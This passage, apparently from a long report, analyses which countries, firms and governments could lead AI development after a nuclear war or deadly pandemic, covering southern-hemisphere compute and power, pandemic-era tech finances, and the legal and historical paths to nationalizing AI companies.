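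If 10,000 chips can finish a run of 10^26 operations in 290 days, then at the same rate the known Australian chips would need 20 months and the known Brazilian chips more than six years. Both estimates assume that someone has first moved all of each country's chips to one place. Colossus 2 in Tennessee has more than 200 times as much compute as the four Australian clusters combined.

The true totals must be higher. Epoch AI estimates that its dataset covered only 10–20% of the world's cluster capacity in March 2025. If that held for Australia, it had between 24,000 and 47,000 H100-equivalents, and even the lower figure would be enough to finish the run in four months. Capacity has probably grown since then. CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI* finds that governments around the world announced more AI infrastructure projects in the first quarter of 2026 than in all of 2024. OpenAI has also agreed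 plans for large sites in Sydney and Patagonia, but these would help in a war only if the chips had already arrived.

Electricity is these countries' strongest asset. New Zealand gets about 58% of its power from hydroelectric dams and 18% from geothermal plants, and experts consulted for the 1987 study expected the dams to keep working for at least two years without major problems. The aluminium smelter at Tiwai Point draws more than 500 megawatts. If the war ended aluminium exports, that power could run 250,000 H100-equivalents, far more than New Zealand has. Iceland's smelters could free even more power. Brazil has large dams, and so many wind farms in its north-east that the grid can't always carry their output. South Africa's electricity supply is weaker, with years of rolling blackouts that eased only recently.

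AI researchers are scarcer in these countries. Australia has less than 3% of the AI authors and inventors counted by Stanford HAI. None of the countries has a leading-edge chip factory, and Brazil's state chip company, Ceitec, makes simple products such as identification tags. The islands with large chip industries (Taiwan, Japan and Singapore) depend heavily on imported food.

The southern countries would have difficulty pooling their resources. Most data between Australia and South America has had to travel through the United States. Google's planned Humboldt cable would connect Chile and Australia directly, but any cable needs powered landing stations and repair ships.

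Because its assets are so small, a southern country would lead AI development only after an unusually destructive war. If NATO and Russia fought and little soot rose into the atmosphere, China would still have about two million H100-equivalents. If the United States and China destroyed each other, Europe would have about a million, and Japan and the Gulf states would probably also be ahead of Australia. A southern country could take the lead if soot also ruined the surviving northern countries, but a war that destructive would also destroy the industries that supply the south with fuel, parts and chips.

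### Running old models

These countries could most easily stay relevant by keeping existing models running. Brazil's known clusters could run 78 copies of a trillion-parameter model, and Australia's could run nearly 300. A government would need the weights and software on local machines before internet cables failed, and engineers who had practised running the model without help from abroad. With an open-weight model, this preparation would cost very little.

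Such models could be especially useful in a country that had lost its suppliers. Wilson, Wood and Boyd note that AI already helps chemists find substitutes for missing ingredients. A model could also help mechanics design replacement parts, though workers would still have to make them. This would speed recovery, but the country would not lead AI development unless it could also improve the models.

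### Taking in firms and scientists

A southern country could gain the ability to develop advanced AI by hosting a foreign developer. The host would need to provide power, a suitable building, food and physical safety, and the developer would need to bring its weights, its code and at least some of its staff. Australia could easily feed the staff. A smelter site would already have a grid connection large enough for a big data centre, though it would still need cooling and network equipment.

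Chips would be the main constraint. Ten thousand of them, in their servers, would fill a large cargo aircraft roughly twice. Moving them would be simple before a war, but afterwards it would require an intact data centre to take them from, a working airport at both ends, and fuel that the host country might want for its farms. American companies already own data centres in Australia and Brazil, whose governments could requisition the chips there if the owners no longer existed.

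Researchers would probably have to move before the catastrophe, since only a small fraction would be likely to get out of a ruined country and find work elsewhere. A developer that already had a research team and a copy of its model weights in Sydney might restart within months. However, it would have to defend another site against theft, so the firms most worried about security might refuse to set one up.

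In a pandemic, an island state that had kept the disease out might not need to move any machines. Its engineers could run American data centres through undersea cables, provided that technicians in the United States kept the power on and replaced broken parts.

### Making chips again

Rebuilding chipmaking is the hardest path because a chip factory depends on many other industries. A rich country could afford the building, but it would also have to replace the foreign suppliers of machines and materials. New Zealand can't make all the parts for its milking machinery. Australia has more industry, but it would still have to create most of these supplier industries from nothing, and the people who could teach the necessary skills might be dead or overseas.

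A country reviving chip production could start with an older, easier process, but the chips would be poor. A 2004 Intel Pentium 4, made on a 90-nanometre process, had about 1.1 million transistors per square millimetre. At that density, the country would need roughly 165 times as much chip area as TSMC's 5-nanometre process for the same number of transistors, and far more electricity for the same work.

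The chip industry took about 16 years to get from the 90-nanometre process to the 5-nanometre one, drawing on engineers and customers worldwide. ChinaTalk's experts expected the loss of Taiwan alone to set the industry back by a decade or more, even with American, Korean and Dutch companies still working. An isolated southern country would have neither the global industry's engineers and customers nor those companies, so several decades seems a fair guess for developing advanced chips there. Published research, salvaged machines and AI models could shorten that, because people would already know which methods work.

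Existing chips might last through part of the period without new ones. If 3% of the remaining working chips failed each year, 40% of the original stock would still work after 30 years, but at a 9% annual failure rate only 6% would.

Trade would be a much quicker way to get chips if South Korea or Japan survived with its factories. Both would badly need food if trade broke down. Australia would have a surplus, and it already sells them coal and natural gas. Exchanging wheat and fuel for chips could restore some supply within a few years, so a southern government might do better to protect its shipping than to build a fab.

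### Bases, ports and stronger powers

Australia's alliance with the United States could make it a target. The study that Green describes assumed that an enemy would destroy at least three joint Australian–American communication facilities, and also considered wider bombing. The best-known joint facility today, Pine Gap, is near Alice Springs, some 2,000 kilometres from Sydney. American submarines are due to start operating from a base near Perth in 2027. Attacks on these sites alone would spare most of the country's data centres, which are mainly in and around Sydney and Melbourne. Ports are a greater worry, because an enemy might want to stop the surviving American fleet from using them for repairs.

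An electromagnetic pulse could set back AI development more than several bombs on remote bases. The 1987 study considered a weapon exploding 400 kilometres above eastern Australia. At that height, the pulse from an explosion over Sydney would just reach Auckland. Green reports an expert estimate that New Zealand could restore perhaps a quarter of its grid in two to ten days, and 40–50% after a year. EPRI's later findings on transformers suggest that this estimate may be too pessimistic.

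Argentina, Brazil and South Africa have no comparable American bases and are less likely targets. Iceland is more exposed because it belongs to NATO, whose aircraft use the airfield at Keflavík. The countries least likely to be attacked are therefore mostly not those at the top of Boyd and Wilson's rankings, which covered only islands.

A surviving great power could also seize the southern countries' assets. After a war between NATO and Russia, China would have by far the strongest intact navy, and Australia would have lost its main protector. But Australia's chips would be a poor reason to invade, because even 47,000 H100-equivalents would add only about 2% to China's stock, and the Australians could destroy them before Chinese troops arrived. Australian food and iron ore would be much more useful to China, and it could buy them without invading.

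Economic pressure is therefore a more likely threat than an invasion. If China controlled most of the remaining supply of new chips, it could decide which southern countries received them and on what terms. A government that needed chips, transformers and medicines might hand over foreign researchers or model weights to get them. Brazil and Argentina would face similar pressure, since China is already among their largest customers.

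## What COVID-19 shows about technology firms in a pandemic

Private companies build today's leading AI models, so a pandemic could change who leads by ruining some companies and enriching others. In the first two years of COVID-19, the biggest technology companies nearly doubled their combined profit. They did so while the disease killed few people of working age, the power stayed on, and rich governments could borrow trillions of dollars to support the companies' customers. A disease that killed several hundred million people would probably remove at least some of these advantages, so technology companies might not profit as they did during COVID-19.

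### Seven companies from 2019 to 2023

The tables cover TSMC and six American companies, including Google's parent, Alphabet. Amounts are in billions of dollars and come from the companies' accounts, except for the market values, which are approximate. Apple's financial year ends in September, Microsoft's in June, and Nvidia's in January of the following year.

| | Revenue 2019 | Revenue 2021 | Revenue 2023 | Profit 2019 | Profit 2021 | Profit 2022 | Profit 2023 |
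|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | 162 | 258 | 307 | 34 | 76 | 60 | 74 |
| Amazon | 281 | 470 | 575 | 12 | 33 | −3 | 30 |
| Apple | 260 | 366 | 383 | 55 | 95 | 100 | 97 |
| Meta | 71 | 118 | 135 | 18 | 39 | 23 | 39 |
| Microsoft | 126 | 168 | 212 | 39 | 61 | 73 | 72 |
| Nvidia | 11 | 27 | 61 | 3 | 10 | 4 | 30 |
| TSMC | 35 | 57 | 69 | 11 | 21 | 34 | 27 |

| | Market value, end of 2019 | End of 2021 | End of 2022 | Employees 2019 (thousands) | Employees 2022 | Employees 2023 | Capital spending 2019 | Capital spending 2021 | Capital spending 2023 |
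|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | 920 | 1,920 | 1,140 | 119 | 190 | 183 | 24 | 25 | 32 |
| Amazon | 920 | 1,690 | 860 | 798 | 1,541 | 1,525 | 17 | 61 | 53 |
| Apple | 1,290 | 2,900 | 2,070 | 137 | 164 | 161 | 10 | 11 | 11 |
| Meta | 590 | 940 | 320 | 45 | 86 | 67 | 15 | 19 | 27 |
| Microsoft | 1,200 | 2,520 | 1,790 | 144 | 221 | 221 | 14 | 21 | 28 |
| Nvidia | 140 | 740 | 360 | 14 | 26 | 30 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
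| TSMC | 300 | 620 | 390 | 51 | 73 | 76 | 15 | 30 | 30 |

The world economy shrank by about 3% in 2020, yet these companies' combined market value rose from about $5.4 trillion at the end of 2019 to $11.3 trillion two years later. In 2022 it fell by 39%, twice as much as the S&P 500 index of large American companies. It passed its old peak in 2023, largely because investors were excited about AI.

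Size alone does not explain these results. Intel's revenue was more than six times Nvidia's in 2019 but had fallen by a quarter by 2023. In 2020, Bloomberg News' *The pandemic will make big companies more dominant than ever* reported that shares in the largest 1% of listed companies had lost 9% that year, while shares in much smaller ones had lost nearly 40%. But *The law of the strongest?* (Franco, Hitschfeld and colleagues, 2024) followed more than 150,000 companies in over 50 countries to the end of 2021 and found that large companies had not outgrown small ones, even in technology. Government aid to small firms explained only part of this. The sample probably leaves out most very small businesses, and in the spring of 2020 unemployment rose more among Americans who had worked for small firms than among those who had worked for large ones. Still, the study gives little reason to expect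 a pandemic to favour every large company.

### Why they grew

Demand moved online because people were stuck at home. Amazon (2022) reported that its consumer business grew by 39% in 2020, and that it had to double its warehouse network in 24 months. Its cloud business, which rents out computing power, grew by 34% a year. Advertising revenue fell at first. From April to June 2020, Google's search advertising revenue fell by 10% while its cloud revenue rose by 43%, and Alphabet's overall profit fell by 30% (Alphabet 2020). By the end of 2021, Alphabet's revenue was growing by 32% a year (Alphabet 2022), but only after its advertisers' customers had started spending again.

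Most technology staff could work from home. Alphabet added nearly 20,000 employees in the year to June 2020, and its research spending rose by 6% that year. Amazon's warehouse workers had to work on site, and the company blamed labour shortages and the Omicron variant for higher costs as late as 2022.

Credit was extremely cheap because central banks had cut interest rates to almost zero. Alphabet borrowed $11.8 billion in 2020, up from $0.3 billion the year before (Alphabet 2021). It borrowed some of that for five years at 0.45% interest.

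Alphabet hardly needed the loans, because it started 2020 with $120 billion in cash and securities, enough to cover about 11 months of its 2019 costs with no revenue. It ended the year with $137 billion after buying back $31 billion of its own shares. Franco and colleagues found that companies with stronger finances before the pandemic lost less revenue. Companies with more debt invested less, including in research.

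Government purchases are harder to measure, because the companies' results do not list them separately. Schools and public agencies bought laptops, cloud services and video-calling software, but some of the largest American government cloud contracts were in preparation before the pandemic. Governments probably helped the companies more by supporting their customers. Congress approved roughly $5 trillion of relief, and *Back to Trend*, a study of card payments in 47 countries, found that the online share of spending surged especially when governments gave money to households in lockdown.

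### How much of the growth lasted

The shift to online shopping mostly reversed. According to the IMF's *Pandemic's E-commerce Surge Proves Less Persistent, More Varied* (2022), which uses the same payment data, the online share of spending rose from 10.3% in 2019 to a peak of 14.9%, then fell to 12.2% in 2021. The peak was 4.3 percentage points above the pre-pandemic trend, but by September 2021 the gap had shrunk to 0.3 points. *Did the COVID-19 pandemic permanently impact e-commerce in the US market?* found a similar return to old patterns in the United States.

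The same test can be applied roughly to the companies. Alphabet's revenue grew by 18% in 2019. At that rate, it would have reached $227 billion in 2021 and $317 billion in 2023. Actual revenue was 14% higher than that in 2021 and 3% lower in 2023. Amazon's revenue grew by 20% in 2019, and it was 15% above that trend in 2021 and 3% below it in 2023. Growth usually slows at very large companies, so revenue this close to the trend in 2023 may mean that the pandemic left both companies with some lasting gain, but inflation also raised their revenue in those years. Nvidia's revenue was far above its earlier trend in 2023 because of demand for AI chips, which had little to do with COVID-19.

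Several companies had hired and built as if the surge would last. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, admitted this when he cut 11,000 jobs in November 2022. Alphabet recorded $2.1 billion in severance and related costs for 2023 (Alphabet, 2024). Amazon cut 18,000 jobs, as Rosenblatt reported in *Amazon reports net loss of $2.7 billion for 2022*. Amazon attributed its 2022 loss to its stake in the electric-vehicle maker Rivian, but its operating income, which excludes the stake, halved.

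Rising interest rates explain much of the fall in share prices. The yield on ten-year American government bonds rose from about 1.5% to 3.9% during 2022. That increase reduces the present value of $100 due in ten years from $86 to $68, and much of a growing technology company's value comes from profits that far in the future.

### How chip production continued

The chip shortage of 2020–2022 came mainly from a jump in demand. Carmakers cancelled orders in the spring of 2020, while people working from home bought computers and games consoles. When carmakers wanted chips again, the fabs were full. A winter storm in Texas and a factory fire in Japan worsened the shortage in 2021. Many of the missing chips were old, cheap types, and carmakers built millions fewer vehicles because they couldn't get them.

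Taiwan's fabs kept running throughout the pandemic. TSMC's revenue rose by 31% in 2020 and by another 25% in 2021, to $56.8 billion, according to Jander's *TSMC* (2022). The company produced more wafers at its existing fabs and raised its capital spending to $30 billion. Some customers paid in advance, and TSMC received NT$80 billion (nearly $3 billion) of these payments in the last quarter of 2021, according to Statementdog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2021 Q4 法說會逐字稿*.

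The pandemic was a weak test of how Taiwan's chip fabs cope with disease. Taiwan closed its borders early and had only seven COVID-19 deaths in 2020. In June 2021, an outbreak among workers at the chip-testing company King Yuan stopped production for two days, and the company expected to lose about a third of that month's output. When the virus spread through most of Taiwan in 2022, vaccines and a milder variant kept the death rate low.

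China's lockdowns in 2022 were harder on factories. Shanghai shut down for about two months from late March. SMIC kept its fabs there running by having staff live on site, but Tesla's car plant stopped for about three weeks and a factory that makes Apple's laptops closed for a time. In October, an outbreak hit the world's largest iPhone factory, Foxconn's Zhengzhou plant, which had about 200,000 workers. Foxconn sealed off the site, and many workers climbed fences and walked home. Others clashed with police in November over pay and conditions. Apple's sales fell by 5% in the last quarter of the year, partly because it had too few iPhones to sell.

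A fab needs a few thousand trained people, so housing them on site is far easier than at a plant the size of Zhengzhou's. COVID-19 offers little evidence on whether a deadlier disease would make staff more willing to stay inside, where they would be safer, or less willing to leave their families.

### What happened in 1918

The influenza pandemic of 1918–1920 is a better guide than COVID-19 to a disease that kills workers. *The Coronavirus and the Great Influenza Pandemic* (Barro, Ursúa and Weng, 2020) estimates that it killed 40 million people, or 2.1% of humanity. Many of the dead were young adults. *What Happened to the US Economy During the 1918 Influenza Pandemic?* (Velde, 2020) estimates that deaths among Americans aged 20 to 60 in 1918 equalled 0.77% of the labour force. COVID-19 killed somewhat over 0.1% of Americans aged 18 to 64.

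The American economy still recovered quickly. Industrial output fell by 20% between July 1918 and January 1919 but rebounded within months, and business failures kept falling. Velde attributes most of the recession to the end of the First World War. However, companies entered the pandemic after a wartime boom, and cities typically closed theatres and other gathering places for only about four weeks. Bodenhorn (2020), in *Business in a Time of Spanish Influenza*, describes the closures as shorter and less sweeping than those of 2020. Even so, Correia, Luck and Verner (2022), in *Pandemics Depress the Economy, Public Health Interventions Do Not*, found that fast, strict measures halved peak mortality in American cities.

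Velde compares Amazon's boom in 2020 to the rise in mail-order sales during the 1918 influenza pandemic. Sales at two large mail-order companies were 13% higher in November 1918 than in August, but by March 1919 they were 11% lower than in August.

In 1918, telephone companies also faced rising demand, but could not meet it. In Jacksonville, Florida, 95 of the local company's 191 operators were absent by 10 October, while sick families were making more calls. The acting manager placed newspaper advertisements begging people not to make unnecessary calls (Associated Press, 2018). The New York company had 20% of its operators off sick and made a similar appeal, according to *Chiffon Veils to Stop Influenza*, a newspaper report from that October. Modern networks connect calls automatically, so they could run longer with half their staff absent, but data centres still need technicians and electricity.

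Barro and colleagues found that, across 42 countries, influenza reduced output per person by about 3% for each 1% of the population it killed. At the world death rate of 2.1%, that is a loss of 6%, similar to a bad recession. If 400 million people died today, or about 5% of humanity, the same ratio would give a loss of 15%. India, the nearest precedent, lost 5.2% of its people, and its output per person fell by 14.6% between 1916 and 1918, close to what the ratio predicts. The match may be partly luck, since India also had a severe drought in 1918. A modern economy could lose much more than 15% if worker absences stopped its power stations, an effect that a linear estimate leaves out.

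### Which advantages would survive a deadlier disease

People would want online services even more in a deadlier pandemic, but many could no longer pay for them. Advertising spending would probably fall as it did in spring 2020 and stay down for longer. Warehouses would lack staff, so Amazon might be unable to deliver its orders even if it had plenty of them.

Deaths alone would slow AI research very little. Under Tadepalli's formula for software progress, losing 5% of researchers would slow research by less than 3%. Remote work could limit infections among the surviving researchers, as long as they had food, electricity and an internet connection at home.

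Money would be less reliable. Barro and colleagues estimate that a death rate of 2.1% raised inflation by 21 percentage points and cut the real return on short-term government debt by 14 points. Real returns on shares fell by 28 points, though that estimate is statistically weak. Inflation of 21% would cut the purchasing power of a cash reserve like Alphabet's by about a sixth. Governments would collect less tax and might find few lenders, so they could hardly repeat the relief payments of 2020.

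AI companies also depend more on continuous investment than they did in 2020. The world now invests nearly $1 trillion a year in AI, over 40 times Alphabet's entire capital spending in 2020. Some companies have borrowed heavily to pay for their share, and Franco and colleagues' results suggest that these companies would be the first to cut research.

After a mild pandemic, with a death rate like COVID-19's, the same large companies would probably still lead AI. They would have enough money to keep developing it, and little evidence suggests that smaller rivals would overtake them.

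In a severe pandemic that killed 2–5% of people but left the grid working, companies with large reserves and many chips of their own would have the best chance of leading AI development. That favours Alphabet over Anthropic and OpenAI, which would have fewer resources to draw on if they lost customers and investors. Alphabet could also wait for new chips, since it decided in 2023 that its servers would remain useful for six years, up from three in 2020. There is less evidence for this case, because the 1918 studies cover factories, mines and shops, and no modern technology company has experienced a pandemic that severe.

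COVID-19 and the 1918 flu give little reason to expect large companies to keep their lead in an extreme pandemic, with perhaps a tenth of the population dead and long power cuts. Their shares and bank balances would buy little, and they would depend on whoever could supply electricity, food and guards. In most places that would be a government, if one still functioned.

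## Whether AI firms would survive or be nationalized

A government that supplied an AI company with electricity, food and guards would probably want some control over it in return. It might ask only for priority use of the company's computers, or it might nationalize the company by taking ownership or direct control of it. How much control it took would depend largely on how much help the company needed and whether officials thought they could run it themselves.

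### How exposed the companies are

Frontier developers commit to buying computing power years before they know what customers will pay for the results. This works as long as investors keep funding them, customers keep buying and courts enforce contracts. Anthropic and OpenAI also get most of their chips and electricity through cloud companies.

In November 2026 Anthropic sold about $81 billion of shares in what the Associated Press called the biggest initial public offering ever. If its revenue stopped, that money would cover about two years of computing at the current rate of nearly $10 billion a quarter, with nothing left for wages. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company has committed to at least $475 billion of future cloud computing. That is nearly 15 years of revenue at the rate of early 2026. Revenue had grown fourteenfold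 in a year, and if that growth continues, the commitment will equal fewer years of revenue. But customers have committed to only about $10.8 billion of future purchases, and many can leave with little or no notice.

Those customers are mostly other companies, and some already doubt that AI is worth the price. *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (Axios, 2026) cites a survey of nearly 1,000 companies in which 40% reported savings from AI of less than 10%. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets, so Anthropic could lose this money just when it needed it.

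A pandemic might hurt Anthropic's finances more than a war would. Sean (2026) explains in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* that the company must pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276 billion for computing capacity as they deliver it, even if it doesn't use that capacity. Much of that debt would never fall due if bombs destroyed the data centres, but Anthropic would owe all of it if a disease ruined its customers and left the data centres running.

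OpenAI is in a weaker position. It had revenue of $10 billion in the third quarter (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*) and an operating loss of $10.9 billion (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*), so it spent about $21 billion. If it lost half its revenue and could not cut its costs, it would need almost $16 billion of outside money every quarter.

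Investors have changed their minds quickly even in a working economy. The PHLX index of chip companies lost a quarter of its value in October and November 2026, according to 24/7 Wall St. Anthropic's shares fell below their offer price within a week of the flotation, though by 4 December they were about 45% above it, as Fortune reported. Google DeepMind is less exposed to such swings than either rival because it can draw on Alphabet's reserves.

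### From priority orders to full ownership

Governments have several options short of buying a company. The table lists them from lightest to heaviest, with their position in American law.

| Form of control | What the state gets | Legal basis in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Priority contract | First place in the queue for existing services | Defense Production Act; well established |
| Compulsory allocation of compute | The choice of who uses which data centres | Defense Production Act; barely used since the 1950s |
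| Forced merger | One developer with the staff and chips of several | No general power; usually a condition of a rescue |
| Temporary seizure | Day-to-day control, while the owners keep their shares | An act of Congress; a few narrow wartime laws remain |
| Full ownership | The shares or assets themselves | An act of Congress, plus compensation |

Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, distinguishes the 1950 Act's routine power to put government orders first from two broader powers. The president can require a company to accept a contract, and can allocate "materials, services, and facilities" for national defence. Facilities presumably include data centres, so the government could order Amazon or Microsoft to give its servers to one developer. Other developers would then lose most of their compute without the government taking them over.

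The law is less clear when the state wants something a company doesn't already make. In February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, threatened to use the act against Anthropic, which refused to let the military use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Rozenshtein thinks the government had a reasonable case for demanding the existing model on new terms, but a weaker one for making Anthropic retrain it. A retrained model looks like a new product, and the regulations normally let companies refuse orders for things they don't supply. Instead of carrying out the threat, Hegseth's department labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and by June the department had moved at least two thirds of its AI work to other suppliers, according to Fortune (2026).

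After a catastrophe, judges would probably read the Defense Production Act generously. CSET's *A DPA for the 21st Century* suggests that the act's allocation power might suit an emergency better than ordinary times. Grabow (2026) complains in *The Defense Production Act* that presidents of both parties have already stretched the act into a general tool for intervening in the economy. In October 2026, President Trump used it to expand oil production and refining, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act to Support U.S. Petroleum Capacity* (2026).

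Seizure is harder to justify. In April 1952 President Truman took over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that he had no power to do so without Congress's approval. In a separate opinion that has since become the standard test, Justice Robert Jackson wrote that a president's power is greatest when Congress has approved an action, uncertain when Congress has said nothing, and weakest when Congress has opposed it. In 1947 Congress had considered giving presidents the power to seize plants in labour disputes and decided against it.

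The Defense Production Act originally included a power to requisition property, but Congress let it lapse in 1953. A 1948 law still lets the president seize a plant whose owner refuses an order for the armed forces, though it was written for goods and may not cover a service such as AI. In a pandemic, Congress could probably pass a law authorizing seizure within days. After a nuclear attack on Washington, there might be no Congress to authorize a seizure or Supreme Court to block one. *Youngstown* would then restrain a president only to the extent that officials and soldiers still respected it.

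The Constitution also requires "just compensation" for property that the government takes. This normally means market value, so a crash makes nationalization cheaper. If a company worth $1.4 trillion lost 95% of its value, the government could buy all of it for $70 billion. In *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?*, Porcaro (2026) suggests that the government could take control of Anthropic for even less by seizing only its special voting shares. These shares let a trust appoint most of the directors and give a company belonging to the founders 50.1% of the votes on other matters. They have no claim on profits, so the government might pay very little for them. Porcaro admits that no court has tested the idea and that the engineers might leave.

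The government could also buy a stake in AI firms. *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (Tech Times, 2026) reports that Trump named OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI as candidates in June. According to Lawfare, the Pentagon has bought shares in other companies without making clear which law allows it. A company about to run out of money would be unlikely to object to such a purchase.

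### How China directs companies without owning them

Chinese officials can usually get what they want from a company without buying it. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* lists their tools, which include Communist Party channels, security reviews, compulsory registration of models, government purchasing and control over who gets compute. State bodies have also bought 1% "golden shares" in subsidiaries of ByteDance and Alibaba, which give them influence far beyond the size of the stake. In November 2020, regulators stopped the payments company Ant Group's stock market listing two days before trading was due to start.

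The Cairo Review argues that if China seized its AI companies outright, it could lose some of its best researchers and slow the companies' work. A 2025 Chinese law reaffirmed that private companies are an important part of the economy. The Chinese state therefore has less need to nationalize than the American state, and more to lose from it while its companies are doing well.

If China stayed out of a NATO–Russia war, this system would probably continue with tighter control over chips. If Chinese cities were destroyed, the government could requisition civilian property under its 2010 mobilization law, but regional officials might keep what they requisitioned.

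### What happened to companies that states took over

| Case | What the state took | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| American railways, 1917–1920 | Operation of nearly all the main lines | Congress returned them in March 1920 |
| American plants, Second World War | About 60 plants, mines and other businesses, mostly over labour disputes | Owners regained nearly all of them, often within months |
| British industries, 1946–1951 | Ownership of coal, railways, electricity, gas, steel and others | Governments sold steel from 1953 and most of the rest between 1986 and 1997 |
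| Bank rescues, 2008 | About 80% of the insurer AIG, a third of Citigroup and, in Britain, up to 84% of RBS | Governments sold their last shares in Citigroup in 2010, AIG in 2012 and RBS in 2025 |

The closest precedent for pooling compute is the US government's takeover of the railways during the First World War. In the winter of 1917, competing companies had jammed the eastern ports with loaded wagons that nobody could unload. President Wilson took over the lines under a 1916 law, ran them as one system and paid the owners rent. Traffic moved better, but wages and other costs rose faster than fares, and the government lost more than $1 billion. The unions wanted the government to buy the railways, but Congress refused because the war was over and the owners were ready to take them back.

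Most of the Second World War seizures changed little inside the plants, where the same managers usually stayed on under an official's supervision. A 1943 law required the government to return a plant within 60 days after production recovered. Seizure worked well enough for ending strikes, but less well for badly run companies. The Navy took over the aircraft maker Brewster in 1942, continued to have trouble with it, and cancelled the company's main contract in 1944.

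Britain's nationalizations lasted longer because the government wanted them to. Labour had won the 1945 election on a promise of public ownership, and the mines and railways were badly worn after the war and unlikely to attract as much private investment as they needed. The Conservatives soon sold most of the steel industry, which was profitable and had willing buyers. Labour renationalized it in 1967, and the Conservatives sold it again in 1988. Coal and the railways needed subsidies, and no government tried to sell them for more than 40 years.

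A government can end up owning a company it never planned to own, as the bank rescues show. The Federal Reserve lent AIG $85 billion when nobody else would, and the government took almost 80% of the company in return. In 2015 a judge ruled that the Federal Reserve had no right to demand the shares, but awarded the former owners nothing because their stock would have been worthless without the rescue. An appeals court later threw out the case. If the government took over a failing AI company, its owners might also get no compensation.

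In all these cases, governments gave up companies only when they wanted to and someone else could take them over. Neither condition is likely to hold soon after a nuclear war. The emergency could last a decade, and there might be no stock market on which to sell an AI company, so a seizure that everyone expected to be temporary could continue for a very long time.

### The argument for taking over

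A chip shortage would be a government's best reason to intervene. With chip factories idle, any computing time a company sold to one customer would be unavailable to hospital systems, grid operators or the leading research team. Pooling the surviving compute in one project could also make up for most of the research lost with the rest of the compute. These are reasons for the government to allocate chips, which it could do without owning any AI developers.

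The lack of private capital is a better argument for state ownership. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) proposes turning the two companies into public agencies if investors abandon them. National laboratories would develop the models, and public bodies resembling water or electricity utilities would run the data centres. The proposal is meant for a burst bubble, and even then the cost would be a problem. The paper puts federal research spending at about $200 billion a year. OpenAI's total spending and Anthropic's spending on compute alone together exceed $120 billion a year at current rates, so the state would have to spend much less than the companies do now. After a nuclear war, it might struggle to pay even the engineers.

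Governments would also worry about theft and misuse, especially if a company could no longer pay its guards. The United States has nationalized a dangerous technology before. From 1946 to 1964, federal law made the government the only legal owner of the material for nuclear weapons, even when private companies ran the plants that produced it. Alex Karp, the head of the defence software company Palantir, told other technology executives in June 2026 that momentum was with those who wanted to nationalize AI developers (Fortune, 2026). Some supporters of nationalization want to go further than buying the companies. Ackerman (2026), in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, argues for taking them without rescuing their owners.

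### The argument that the companies would last

In taking over an AI developer, a government might destroy the technical lead it wanted. *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, by a former employee of a frontier developer who writes as jhallard, describes how this could happen. The state first demands the current model, which falls behind the best within months. It then demands the next model, whose training makes it refuse some military requests, and forces the company to retrain it. The staff obey slowly, and three or four important researchers resign. Investors lose confidence, and the company can't pay for the computing it has ordered. The state guarantees the company's debts in return for board seats, and ends up controlling a company that no longer leads the field.

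This argument is persuasive for 2026 but weaker after a catastrophe, because it assumes that rivals keep releasing better models and that researchers can find work elsewhere. A seized model might stay the best for years, and an engineer whose family depended on government rations would hesitate to resign. The argument would be stronger in a pandemic that left several developers operating.

The companies' know-how would still protect them to some extent, because officials can't force people to have good ideas. jhallard expects this protection to weaken as AI systems take over research. A government could easily ruin a developer that depends on 200 irreplaceable people, but it would have much less trouble managing one in which 15 executives run automated research.

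Some critics object to state control of AI on principle. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that every major technological revolution has brought similar calls for political control. That warning is fair in ordinary times, but it has less bearing on a country whose investors have disappeared.

A company could also be in better shape than the state trying to control it. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have data centres, staff and customers on several continents, so they could lose their American business and keep part of the rest. They could supply a damaged government with payment systems and communications that it could no longer run itself. That would give them a strong bargaining position, although they would still need someone to defend their buildings and power lines.

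In a country with a working government, the most likely result is a private company that takes orders from the state. The Cairo Review expects something similar even without a catastrophe, in which companies stay private but the state increasingly controls access and release. A severe pandemic would probably speed this up by leading the government to rescue companies in exchange for shares. After a NATO–Russia war, a surviving American government would have good reason to allocate all the compute it could find. It might leave the engineers on a company payroll or put them under military command. If the government had collapsed, formal nationalization would mean little, and the company would have to bargain with whoever controlled its data centre.

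### Moving abroad

A threatened company could try to leave the country. When Germany invaded the Netherlands in May 1940, the electronics company Philips moved its legal headquarters to Curaçao, in the Caribbean, and several of its directors escaped to the United States. The move helped keep its foreign businesses out of German control, but it did not protect the main factories in Eindhoven, which worked under German supervision until 1944.

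An AI developer moving abroad could take more of its value with it than Philips could, because weights and code are easy to carry. It would have to leave before its government stopped it. In June 2026 the American government temporarily restricted access to Anthropic's Fable 5 because of a reported way around its safeguards, so officials are prepared to intervene at short notice. The developer would also need chips at its destination. Its contracts with Amazon or Google would help only if they had spare capacity there and the local government let them honour the contracts.

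Google DeepMind would find it easiest to relocate outside the United States, since its headquarters and many of its researchers are already in London. If a war between the United States and China spared Britain, it could be the strongest remaining AI team, provided it had copies of its weights outside the United States and enough chips in Europe. The British government could also take control of its assets there, since the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 allows ministers to requisition property in an emergency, with or without compensation.

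## Military control of AI and the wartime history of computing

If an AI company lost its customers, its power supply and its guards, soldiers might be the first people able to help. Armed forces keep fuel, vehicles and engineers ready for emergencies, and their members expect to keep working when civilians have stopped. They could therefore end up running what remained of a country's AI industry even if nobody had planned it. It is less clear whether they could also improve AI models. The best evidence comes from early computing, which armed forces largely paid for.

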